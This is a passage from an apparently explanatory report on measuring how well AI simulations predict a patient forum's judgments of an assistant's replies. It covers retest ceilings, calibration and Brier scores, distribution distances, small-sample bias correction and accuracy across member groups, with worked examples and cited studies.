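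The correlations were much less encouraging. For each question, Zhang and Ma checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. Most of these correlations were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were within the range expected from random answers. The correlations were higher when the researchers compared each person's answers with their twin's across several questions. The games in the survey study showed the same pattern. A model can do well on this second measure by learning which questions get high answers from everyone.

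Human inconsistency may explain part of the weak correlations, since a model cannot predict differences between people that disappear within two weeks. But it cannot explain all of the twins' errors. In an experiment on whether an irrelevant number influences people's estimates of how many countries there are in Africa, twins built with Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but at most 9.4% of the twins did in the five models with reported figures. Retesting the participants more often would not have fixed these errors, because the twins were failing to reproduce how people think.

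### How stable moral judgments are

Ceilings from general surveys may not apply to judgments of an assistant's conduct. In the retest by Park and colleagues, people repeated 79% of their answers to the 30 questions about social and moral attitudes, and the best prompted simulation matched 69%, about ten points lower. On questions about facts and behaviour, people repeated 85% of their answers and the simulation matched 81%, about four points lower.

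Stability also varied between moral topics. The average two-week correlation was 0.90 for answers about sex and abortion, 0.90 for suicide, and 0.75 for gender roles and the family. The forum members' judgments may well be less stable than any of these, because hardly any members will have thought about whether an AI assistant should discuss a missed dose, whereas many Americans have had decades to make up their minds about abortion.

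*On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) offers a closer comparison because it covers kidney allocation, the problem for which Freedman and colleagues built their tie-breaking weights. In ten sessions over two weeks, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked the same people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants changed their answers to controversial choices around 10% to 18% of the time. Their answers were less stable on choices that they found difficult and took longer to make.

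If those percentages measure how often people depart from their usual answers, q is between 0.82 and 0.90. A perfect model could match 82% to 90% of a person's answers to the controversial choices, while two answers from the same person would match only about 70% to 82% of the time. Ten sessions show far better than two which choices a person answers the same way every time and which she answers almost at random.

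The forum's moderators most need predictions for hard cases, where two principles conflict, as in the dizziness case. Members are probably least consistent on these cases. A retest on a random sample of replies would include polite answers to easy questions and so set the ceiling too high for the hard cases. The moderators should therefore estimate the ceiling for hard cases separately.

A whole group's opinion can also change over time. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many of the teams found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". The company suggests that consultations should be thorough enough to capture values that rarely change, but sensitive or frequent enough to detect real shifts in opinion.

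The announcement gives no figures for these changes, so it is hard to know how large they were or whether the same people changed their answers. Some movement in the results is inevitable if different people take part each day. If the forum asks 100 randomly chosen members on Monday and another 100 on Tuesday, and the true approval rate is 70% on both days, the two results will differ by more than six points about a third of the time, even if nobody changes their mind.

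Conversely, individuals can change their answers while the group's result stays the same. If all 10,000 members approve of the dizziness reply with a probability of 70% each time the moderators ask, the approval rate will be very close to 70% every time, but each member will repeat her own answer only 58% of the time. If 7,000 members always approve and 3,000 never do, the approval rate is also 70%, but every member is perfectly consistent. Retesting the same members can distinguish these two forums, which a poll cannot do. Low retest agreement therefore limits claims about individual members much more than claims about the approval rate.

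### Noise, a change of mind or no view at all

A low retest score has several possible explanations, with different consequences for the moderators. A member may have a settled view but press the wrong button, in which case the best prediction is her usual answer. She may have changed her mind, perhaps after a bad experience with the assistant, in which case the moderators need newer evidence. Or she may never have had a view about the reply and answered only because they asked.

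Two rounds of questions cannot separate noise from real change, but three can. If answers contain only noise, the first round correlates with the third as strongly as with the second. If people are changing their minds, the correlation weakens as time passes. Under the assumptions that answers are equally reliable in every round and that opinions drift without tending to return, the reliability is:

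reliability = (correlation of rounds 1 and 2 × correlation of rounds 2 and 3) / correlation of rounds 1 and 3

Suppose rounds 1 and 2 correlate at 0.6, as do rounds 2 and 3. If rounds 1 and 3 also correlate at 0.6, the reliability is 0.6 and nobody's opinion has really changed. If rounds 1 and 3 correlate at only 0.45, the reliability is 0.8 and much of the inconsistency between rounds is real change. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used three rounds, six to eight days apart, in which people judged the same acts in life-and-death dilemmas.

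Park and colleagues checked their two-week retest against Hout and Hastings's earlier estimates of the reliability of General Social Survey questions, which came from people who answered three times at two-year intervals. Across the 131 questions in both studies, the average reliability was 0.73 and the average two-week correlation was 0.81. Real change over the two weeks would have pushed the correlation below the reliability, so there was probably little of it. Park and colleagues suggest that people remembered some of their first answers, or that answering online made them more consistent. If memory did play a part, the true ceiling is lower than the 88% from the formula above.

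The most troubling possibility is that people have no view. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses this possibility in the human ratings that developers use to train AI models. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers are "non-attitudes", given by people who hold no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. On several political issues, the answers people gave months apart were so weakly related that many people seemed to be answering at random.

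Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, where there is no underlying preference for a model to learn, from preferences that people construct on the spot. A member might never have thought about missed doses but still care about both safety and frankness. If the question makes her think of safety, she approves of the assistant's caution, and if it makes her think of frankness, she doesn't. Her answers vary, but they reflect those concerns. If she approves in 75% of contexts, the researchers accept that a model could reasonably treat this as a weak preference.

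Inconsistent answers can lean in particular directions instead of cancelling out, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in two data sets of ratings of AI conversations and prompts. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A model that predicted the original majority perfectly would therefore be wrong about the remaining raters' majority verdict on those prompts.

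This does not show that the consistent raters' verdicts are correct. Removing raters makes each group smaller, so some close majorities would flip even if researchers removed people at random. Inconsistent raters may also be the ones who find a question difficult, and excluding them would make the community look more certain than it is. Even consistent raters may not be judging what researchers want them to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give very stable ratings, but those ratings cannot be compared with the ratings of someone who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

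To distinguish these cases, the moderators could ask 200 members to judge the same ten replies three times, some weeks apart, with "I have no view" as a possible answer. They could also reword some of the questions. A member whose answer changes with the wording is probably forming it on the spot. One who moves from approval to disapproval and stays there has more likely changed her mind, and the moderators should judge predictions for her against her later answers. The model should also be able to predict "no view", since otherwise it will assign a verdict to members who don't have one.

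## Checking predicted shares of approval

The moderators can truthfully tell the members that "the majority would approve" of a reply whether 55% or 95% of them would. Of the 10,000 members, 500 object if the share is 95%, compared with 4,500 if it is 55%. A model that predicts 95% when the true share is 55% gets the majority verdict right but undercounts the objectors by 4,000. If the moderators want to say how much support a reply has, they need to check the predicted share of approval.

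### How far apart two distributions are

For a yes-or-no question, the error is the difference between the predicted and the true share, which is 40 points in that example. When a question has more than two possible answers, each answer has its own error, and researchers combine these errors in different ways.

The total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs. It equals the share of people the model has put in the wrong category. The earth mover's distance also counts how far the model has misplaced them. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving everyone by one category counts as 1.

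Suppose members rate the dizziness reply from 1 to 5, and two models predict the ratings:

| | Choose 1 | Choose 2 or 3 | Choose 4 | Choose 5 | Total variation distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0% | | |
| Model A | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 steps |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.9 steps |

Model A predicts the right number of opponents but overstates how much the supporters like the reply. Model B predicts no opponents at all. B does better on total variation distance, which treats all wrong categories alike, but A does better on earth mover's distance, because moving 70% of people by one step adds up to less than moving 30% of them by three. Earth mover's distance is the better measure for moderators who worry about overlooking opposition.

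*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for ordered answers. For each point on the scale except the last, researchers find the share of people at or below it in each distribution, then add up the differences. For Model B, the differences are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The paper then divides this sum by the largest possible distance, so that results run from 0 to 1. On a five-point scale that distance is four steps, so Model B's 0.9 becomes 0.225. The same error therefore looks much smaller in a paper that divides this way than in one that doesn't.

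The choice of measure can also change which model ranks highest. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models' predictions with people's answers to security surveys, and the models ranked very differently under its two distance measures. The models reproduced the general shape of the answers but predicted rare answers too often, and only the second measure penalised this heavily.

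### Calibrated on average, wrong about every reply

A model can be well calibrated and still get every approval rate wrong. Suppose it predicts 70% approval for each of ten replies, but the true rate is 50% for five of them and 90% for the other five. Members approve 70% of the time across all ten, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though each prediction is off by 20 points.

The Brier score detects this. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of approval and what a member actually did, counting approval as 1 and disapproval as 0. Lower is better. If the model predicts 70%, each member who approves adds 0.3² = 0.09, and each member who disapproves adds 0.7² = 0.49. For a reply with true approval rate p and predicted rate q, the average is:

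expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the model's error. The second comes from disagreement between members, and no prediction of the approval rate can remove it. For the ten replies, the scores are:

| Prediction | Average predicted approval (true average 70%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every reply | 70% | 0.21 |
| The true rate for each reply | 70% | 0.17 |
| 100% for every reply | 100% | 0.30 |

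Squaring the differences keeps the score from rewarding exaggeration. If the moderators used the absolute difference instead, then for a reply with 70% approval, an honest prediction of 70% would have an average error of 0.42, and an exaggerated prediction of 100% would have an average error of only 0.30. Statisticians call a score "proper" if a forecaster can't improve it, on average, by misreporting the probabilities. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. The log score is based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer that came up. It penalizes false certainty more heavily, because the penalty is infinite if even one member gives an answer the model had ruled out.

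Researchers can also split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + overall uncertainty

Resolution measures how far the model separates cases with high approval from cases with low approval. In the example, overall uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Predicting 70% for every case and predicting the true rates both give zero miscalibration, but resolution is zero in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

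Park and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they asked the simulations of 200 participants for the probability of each survey answer. The simulations given only demographics were the best calibrated, with a miscalibration of 0.0001, compared with 0.0014 for those given interview and survey answers. Someone choosing by calibration alone would have picked the demographics-only simulations, even though they were hardly better than a baseline that gave everyone the sample's overall answer shares. They reduced that baseline's Brier score by 3%, while the simulations with richer material reduced it by 28%.

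### A doubtful model or a divided community

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) points out that the same probability can represent either variation in the answers people give or uncertainty about whether the model is wrong. A model's 70% probability of approval may therefore reflect disagreement within the community or uncertainty in the prediction.

Suppose one model confidently predicts that 70% of the forum's members approve and 30% don't. Another gives a 70% chance that every member approves and a 30% chance that nobody does. Both give a randomly chosen member a 70% chance of approving, but two random members would agree 58% of the time under the first prediction and always under the second. One member's honest answer would show which of the second model's two possibilities is true, but would barely change the first model's estimate. The moderators should therefore ask for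 an estimated share and a range, such as "70%, probably between 60% and 80%".

The same ambiguity affects predictions about one person. The model may give the woman with the blood-pressure tablets a 70% chance of approving only because it has little information about her, and she may be firmly opposed.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the standard measure of calibration, expected calibration error, confuses the model's doubt with people's disagreement. It groups predictions by the model's confidence in its top answer, then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of cases where that answer matches the human majority. This makes sense if each case has a right answer and the majority chose it.

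Suppose every reply has a true approval rate of 70%, and a model predicts exactly that. Its top answer, "approve", matches the majority every time, so the measure gives an error of 0.30, the difference between 100% accuracy and 70% confidence. The model would have to predict 100% approval to get a perfect score.

Baan and colleagues tested this on a data set in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair of sentences had 100 human judgments, and the data set's creators had picked pairs that had already divided a smaller panel. The researchers scored an "oracle" that reported the true share of people who gave each answer. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14, although RoBERTa is an older language model that was often wrong.

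The researchers tried a common repair, using a single adjustment to soften all of RoBERTa's probabilities. This cut its calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, so the lower calibration error made the predictions look better than they were. The adjustment reduced some of the worst errors but spoiled some predictions that had been almost exactly right.

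Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted and human distributions case by case, using total variation distance. They add two less demanding checks, which test whether the model ranks the answers correctly by popularity and whether its distribution is as spread out as the human one. To see what error is achievable, they drew 20 of the 100 human judgments for each pair and treated those as a prediction. These samples had far smaller errors than the model.

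*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps parts of the old measure but compares the model's top answer with a randomly drawn person's answer instead of the majority's. If the model correctly predicts that 70% of members approve, its top answer matches a random member's 70% of the time, so it has no calibration error. This answers the objection about the oracle, but predicting 70% for all ten replies in the earlier example would also give no calibration error. The paper therefore adds the Brier and log scores, which distinguish these predictions from perfect ones.

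*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) scores separately how well a model identifies the cases that divide people and how accurately it predicts the shares. The first score is the correlation between the predicted variance, p(1 − p), and the observed variance. A model that predicts 80%, 85% and 95% approval for replies with true rates of 60%, 70% and 90% correctly identifies which replies are more divisive but understates the disagreement. The forum would need both scores because the variance is the same at 30% and 70%, so a model could predict 30% approval for every reply with a true rate of 70% and still get a perfect correlation.

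Developers can also train a model on the spread of human answers. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), five people rated the severity of each of 9,553 online comments. A model trained on all five ratings did better on the Brier score, the log score and total variation distance than models without that training. For a comment that split the raters two to three, the model's probabilities followed the split, while an adjusted baseline put most of its probability on one severity level.

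### How accurate predictions distort a total

Suppose the model gives 6,000 forum members a 90% chance of approving of a reply and the other 4,000 a 40% chance, and both figures are right. The true approval rate is (6,000 × 0.9 + 4,000 × 0.4) / 10,000, or 70%.

If the moderators ask for one verdict per member, the model should choose the more likely one, which is "approve" for the 6,000 and "disapprove" for the 4,000. It will be correct for about 78% of members, the best score possible with the information it has, but its predicted approval rate will be 60%. If the model instead draws each verdict at random according to the member's probability of approving, the predicted approval rate will be about 70%, but only 70% of the individual verdicts will be correct.

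The moderators can avoid the choice by keeping the probabilities. They can use the more likely verdict to predict one member's judgment, and average the 10,000 probabilities to predict the approval rate. The average will be correct if the probabilities are calibrated.

Predicting each member's most likely rating tends to remove the extremes of the scale. If a member might choose anything from 2 to 5, the best guess may be 4, and it may also be 4 for many members like her. The predicted ratings then vary less than the real ones, even though each guess was sensible. For this reason, *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports accuracy for individuals separately from total variation distance for the population.

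### Distortions in the simulated survey

Park and colleagues measured the problem in the simulations of their 1,052 participants, whose accuracy on individual answers had reached 72.8%. They compared simulations that had only demographics with simulations that had the interview and survey answers, using eight distortions that earlier researchers had reported:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | Participants | Share of the gap closed |
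|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Earth mover's distance from participants' answers, in steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions, ignoring sign | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
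| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology, ignoring sign | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess of self-interested, "rational" choices in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the demographic simulations and the participants the richer simulations closed. For the spread of answers, it is (0.87 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 57%. The median across the eight measures was 53.5%. None of the distortions disappeared, and the one in the economic games did not shrink at all.

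Any good predictor that picks likely answers would produce some of this compression. The decision trees that Park and colleagues trained on the participants' other answers also produced too little variety, with a spread of 0.85. The richer simulations' spread of 0.87 is therefore about what one should expect, while the demographic simulations' spread of 0.70 is well below that.

The excessive correlations are a less excusable problem, and one that is easier to miss. Correlations between answers to pairs of questions were 1.74 times as strong in the richer simulations as among participants, compared with 1.45 times for the decision trees. The simulated people were too consistent, so those with one conservative opinion were too likely to hold the others.

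A forum that checks one reply at a time can't tell whether the same members object each time. Suppose two replies each have 70% approval. If members' views of the two are unrelated, 9% of members object to both, but if the same people object each time, 30% do. A model could predict both approval rates perfectly and still be wrong about whether the same group is repeatedly outvoted. To check this, moderators need to have some members judge several replies, then compare the predicted and actual shares of members who object to more than one.

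A better figure in the table doesn't always mean a better simulation. Park and colleagues also tried simulations based on a short paragraph that participants had written about themselves. In these simulations, correlations between questions averaged 0.18, closer to the human 0.12 than in the richer simulations. But these simulations were the least accurate about individuals, and the researchers attribute the weak correlations to noise. Similarly, a model they trained on demographics and other participants' answers closed 86% of the gap in experimental effects by predicting almost no effects.

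Training the smaller Qwen model on other participants' answers to the same questions, together with each person's interview and survey material, closed a median of 69% of the gap. The distortions also depend on the model. When given only demographics, the older GPT-4o compressed the spread of answers very little.

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, found much the same in a European survey of people over 50. Simulations given seven demographic facts about each person drifted towards the average answer and gave too few extreme answers. Simulations given about 175 of each person's survey answers did this less, but still gave too few extreme answers. The two studies are not fully independent, because two researchers worked on both.

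### How well current models predict opinion

The broadest test of predicted distributions is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. It combines 20 data sets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, and compares each predicted distribution with the shares of people who chose each answer. The score is based on total variation distance:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction / distance of an even split)

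For the dizziness case, an even split between "approve" and "disapprove" misses the true 70% by 20 points. A prediction of 62% misses by eight and scores 60. A prediction of 100% misses by 30 and scores −50, so a model that gets the majority right can do worse than one that knows nothing. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole data set, because the formula breaks down when people really are evenly split.)

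The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. These models are old, and the newest ones probably do better, since scores rose with model size and correlated closely with performance on tests of general knowledge. Giving models more time to reason did not improve their scores. The models did best on ordinary survey questions and worse on questions where people had to choose an action, including the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars.

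Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after training to follow instructions, and found that the training helped on questions where people agreed and hurt where they were divided. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a level equivalent to a split of about 76–24 on a yes-or-no question. The dizziness case, at 70–30, is more divided than that, in the range where the training hurt. These results compare versions of the same model, though, and large models with the training still had the highest scores overall.

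Hu and colleagues asked the trained models directly for the percentages, which worked much better than using the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls this approach estimation. The alternative is to have a model play many respondents and count their answers.

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tried that alternative with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It created a digital twin of each respondent in three national surveys from early 2026, with 3,398 to 6,700 people in each. Its report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) found that the predicted shares were off by an average of 12 points across nearly 300 questions, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of them. For example, the twins' predicted approval of President Trump was 46%, while the surveys found 34%. With errors this large, a prediction that 60% of members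 approve of the assistant's reply would not establish that most of them do.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that separate twins were meant to allow for variation between similar people. The twins produced far too little variation. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults.

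Asked how well "keeps his promises" describes the president, people and twins answered as follows:

| | Very well | Fairly well | Not too well | Not at all well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 16% | 22% | 21% | 40% |
| Digital twins | 5% | 48% | 44% | 3% |

The total variation distance is about 0.49, so nearly half of the twins' answers would have to change category to match the distribution of people's answers. Almost none of the twins answered "not at all well", the most common answer among people, at 40%. The twins also chose "not sure" too rarely. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that when an opinion question offered that option, people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%.

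Pew ran the model at a low reasoning setting, and stronger models have since come out. Many of Pew's questions were also about current events, and opinions on those are hard to predict from older material. But community members' judgments of a new assistant may resemble opinions about this year's news more than long-held attitudes.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a preregistered test. The researchers created 1,271 simulated respondents from answers people gave in 2025, and used them to predict the averages and variances of the answers to new questions before people answered them in 2026.

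### Correcting predictions with a small human sample

A biased model can still be useful if the moderators measure its bias. They can collect a small random sample of real judgments, compare it with the model's predictions of those judgments, and subtract the average error from the predicted share. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) developed this idea into a general method with valid margins of error.

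Suppose the model predicts every member's verdict on every reply from last month, and 72% of the predicted verdicts are approvals. The moderators then audit 200 of these judgments, chosen at random, by asking the members concerned. The model had predicted 71% approval for the audited judgments, but only 63% of the members approve. The corrected estimate is:

corrected share = predicted share overall + (human share in the audit − predicted share in the audit)

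= 72% + (63% − 71%) = 64%

The same sum can start from the human answers: 63% + (72% − 71%) = 64%. Here the model adds only one percentage point. Its predictions suggest that the audit happened to include slightly less popular judgments than average, and the added point corrects for that.

The correction removes the bias at any level of accuracy, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the model is good at predicting individual judgments. From the 200 human answers alone, the margin of error is ±6.7 points. With the correction, it depends on how many of the audited judgments the model got right:

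| Audited judgments predicted correctly | Margin with the correction | Human judgments needed for the same margin | Margin with the best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | ±7.5 points | 159 | ±6.3 points |
| 80% | ±6.1 points | 241 | ±5.5 points |
| 90% | ±4.2 points | 498 | ±4.1 points |

These figures assume that the audited judgments are independent, that each prediction is either yes or no, and that the full set of predictions is very large. Using a model that is right 70% of the time gives a worse estimate than ignoring it, because its errors add more noise than its predictions remove. The last column shows a later refinement, which multiplies the model's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1. A poor model gets a low weight, so it does little harm. Even so, a model with 80% accuracy improves the estimate here only as much as about 90 extra human judgments would.

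Researchers have started to apply such corrections to simulated respondents. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats a model's answers as "potentially informative observations" to use alongside human ones. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) considers correction, which it calls rectification, together with prompting and fine-tuning. The human answers must be divided between these methods, because a judgment used to train the model cannot also measure its error. If the model had memorised the 200 audited answers, it would predict 63% for them, the correction would be zero, and the estimate would stay at 72%.

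The method also requires the audited judgments to be a random sample of all the judgments the estimate covers. Suppose the moderators audit only replies about treatment, which make up a quarter of the total. The model overestimates approval by eight points on those and is right about the rest, so its overall estimate of 72% is only two points too high. The correction still subtracts all eight points and gives 64%, which is further from the true rate of 70% than the original estimate was. The calculated margin of error doesn't include this error.

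An audit that relies on volunteers can fail in the same way. If annoyed members are more likely to respond, the human share will be too low, and the formula will count the difference as the model's error. Moderators can audit more of the difficult replies if they select each reply with a known probability and weight the results to match, so that a reply with twice the usual chance of selection counts half as much.

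The correction applies to an average and cannot fix individual predictions. Suppose the model predicts 70% for each of the ten replies, but the true rate is 50% for half of them and 90% for the other half. A large audit across all ten will find no average error, and the corrected rate will stay at 70%. To claim that 70% approve of the dizziness reply, the moderators need a random sample of judgments of that reply.

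## Checking the fit to one community and to the groups within it

A model can predict the forum's approval rates accurately without learning anything about the forum. If most people anywhere would approve of a referral to a pharmacist, a prediction made for the general public would score almost as well. The score can also be high even when the predictions are usually wrong for one group of members. The moderators need a separate check for each problem.

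### This person or anybody

Park and colleagues tested whether their simulations resembled the individual participants or just a typical respondent. For 200 participants, they compared each person's simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person.

| Material given to the simulation | Agreed with the generic simulation | Agreed with the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 75% | 61% |
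| Interview and survey answers | 64% | 73% |

The demographic simulations were more similar to a simulation of no particular person than to the people they were meant to represent. An accuracy of 61% would not have shown this by itself. The richer simulations were more similar to the participants than to the simulation of no particular person. They still agreed with the participants less often than the participants agreed with themselves two weeks later, which was 80% of the time.

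Some agreement with a generic answer is normal, because many people give typical answers. But a simulation with no personal information can match participants at most about 59% of the time, which is how often the most common answer matches them. Perfect simulations would give the participants' own answers, so they too would agree with the generic simulation at most about 59% of the time. Even the richer simulations agreed with it 64% of the time, so they were probably a little too typical.

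### Every prediction against every community

The forum can use the same design with communities in place of people. Suppose a nurses' forum and a parents' forum agree to judge the same 40 replies. The moderators have the model predict approval rates for each of the three communities, and once more with no community named. They score all four sets of predictions against each community's held-out judgments. The table shows the average error in points, so lower is better.

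| Prediction made for | Error on the patients' answers | Error on the nurses' answers | Error on the parents' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' forum | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Nurses' forum | 14 | 9 | 16 |
| Parents' forum | 9 | 17 | 11 |
| No community named | 9 | 13 | 9 |

The moderators should compare figures within a column, because those errors are measured against the same human answers. The prediction for the nurses clearly fits the nurses best. The prediction for the parents fits them worse than the generic prediction does, so it has not captured anything useful about them. The prediction for the patients' forum is ahead by one point, which could easily be luck with only 40 replies.

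Comparing one model's scores across communities is misleading, because some communities are easier to predict than others. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) reports a test of this design on humour. The researchers trained models on preferences from three sources and tested each model on all three. The model trained on a source called ScaleAI was right more often on Reddit (72% of the time) than on ScaleAI (64%), but the model trained on Reddit was right 83% of the time on Reddit. On every source, the model trained on that source scored highest. With a weaker method that scored each text separately, one of the models came last on its own source.

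The humour sources may differ in their kinds of joke as well as their audiences, so the matching models may have done better partly because they were familiar with a kind of joke. The comparison between the three forums avoids this problem because all three judged the same replies.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested whether models simulate some countries less accurately because people in those countries disagree more with one another. With native-language prompts, internal disagreement explained little of the difference between countries. The median correlation between a country's internal disagreement and how accurately models simulated it was only 0.18 across eight models.

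The generic prediction is also closer to some communities' judgments than to others'. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) sets out a way to compare a model's answers with the average answers of every country in a survey. The moderators could make the same comparison with communities instead of countries. If the model's answers already resemble the patients' forum more than any other community when none is named, naming the forum may add little, even when the prediction fits it well.

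Some features that help predict one community's judgments also work in other communities. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) describes models trained on one Reddit community and tested on others. Using the wording of the text made the models more accurate overall, but what they learned from it was specific to the community. The pace and structure of the discussion were less informative but transferred better. Models using only pace and structure lost very little accuracy when trained on AskMen and tested on AskWomen, or the reverse.

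### What the community's name adds

In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which of two Reddit comments a community had preferred, as measured by upvotes. Adding the community's name raised accuracy on held-out pairs by at most 1.2 points, with the largest gain for communities about gender and sexuality (from 63.3% to 64.5%). For science communities, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 66.2%.

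That doesn't prove the predictions were generic, because a question often reveals where it was posted. When the researchers had a model write replies, naming the community helped more if the question alone didn't identify it. The model would likewise infer from a question about a missed dose that it was probably dealing with patients.

The researchers also gave the reply-writing model the name of another community, chosen at random, on the same broad topic. They then told GPT-4 the right community's name and asked which reply would get more upvotes there. GPT-4 preferred the reply written for the right community between 52% of the time (finance) and 59% of the time (politics). But no members judged these replies. If both models had learned the same caricature of a community, GPT-4 would prefer replies that fit it.

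Models also seem to identify a community more easily than they predict what it prefers. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested 17 models on data from 6,919 Reddit communities. In one task, GPT-4o saw a post, several responses and the community's preferences among them, and picked the right community from a list 84% of the time, perhaps partly because the community could be identified from the post itself. It picked a community's preferred response from about four options only 39% of the time, and the best model reached 40%. Reddit publishes upvotes minus downvotes, so the researchers had to estimate how many of each there were, and errors in those estimates may explain some of the models' apparent mistakes. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, so an average across thousands of communities may overstate how accurate a model is for a small forum.

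### Knowledge of a community or an assumption about it

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) simulated survey respondents from 30 European countries. When the model was given only a respondent's basic demographics, its national averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03 across questions. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding more details about the respondent did not consistently improve it.

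Wang concludes that the name triggers an assumption about the whole country, which information about the individual does not change. The assumption could reflect what people there think or what others say about them, and agreement with the national averages cannot distinguish the two. The study's design includes a partial check that gives every respondent the wrong country's name and keeps the rest of the profile the same. If the name carries information specific to the country, predictions for the respondent's real country should get worse. The moderators could run a similar check by telling the model that their members belong to the nurses' forum.

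Wang also tested a baseline without a language model, the average of neighbouring countries' real answers. This baseline predicted the countries' averages more accurately than any version of the simulation and ranked the countries about as well. The two models in the study were small, and a leading model might do better. Still, the forum should use a similar baseline if it can. If another patients' forum has already judged the replies, copying its approval rates may work better than asking a model.

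A more direct test is to score only the difference between a community and a reference group. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model to predict how groups' answers differ from a reference distribution. On the kinds of surveys used in training, it got the direction of the difference right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about as well as the trained model and were more accurate on new questions.

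Suppose 66% of the general public would approve of the dizziness reply. The forum's true rate is 70%, so the difference is +4 points. A prediction of 75% for the forum gets the direction right but more than doubles the difference. A prediction of 66% is closer to the true rate, but it earns no credit for identifying what is distinctive about the forum because it matches the public rate. The moderators need a large public sample for this test, because subtracting the measured public rates from both the predictions and the forum's answers adds any chance error in those rates to both sets of differences, making them look more alike than they are.

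### A score of 85% that fails every carer

Suppose 8,500 of the forum's members are patients and the other 1,500 are carers who look after a relative. A carer asks about her father's tablets, and the assistant refuses to discuss them without his agreement. Every patient approves of the refusal and every carer disapproves. A model that predicts approval for everyone is correct for 85% of members but wrong for every carer.

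A second model that predicts correctly for 80% of each group has a lower overall score but is far more useful to the carers. Averaging the two groups' accuracies, so that each group counts equally, gives 50% for the first model and 80% for the second.

The moderators could still publish "approve" as the majority verdict, as long as they added that the carers object.

An accurate overall approval rate can hide the same problem. Suppose 79% of patients and 19% of carers approve of the dizziness reply, which gives 70% overall. A model that predicts 76% for patients and 36% for carers also gets 70%. Its prediction is 3 points too low for patients and 17 points too high for carers, but the errors cancel because there are many more patients.

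### Gaps between groups in the simulated survey

Park and colleagues measured how much the accuracy of their survey simulations varied between groups. For each way of dividing the participants, they subtracted the lowest group's accuracy from the highest group's. They did the same with participants' consistency over two weeks. The figures are in percentage points.

| Groups defined by | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | Participants' own consistency |
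|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
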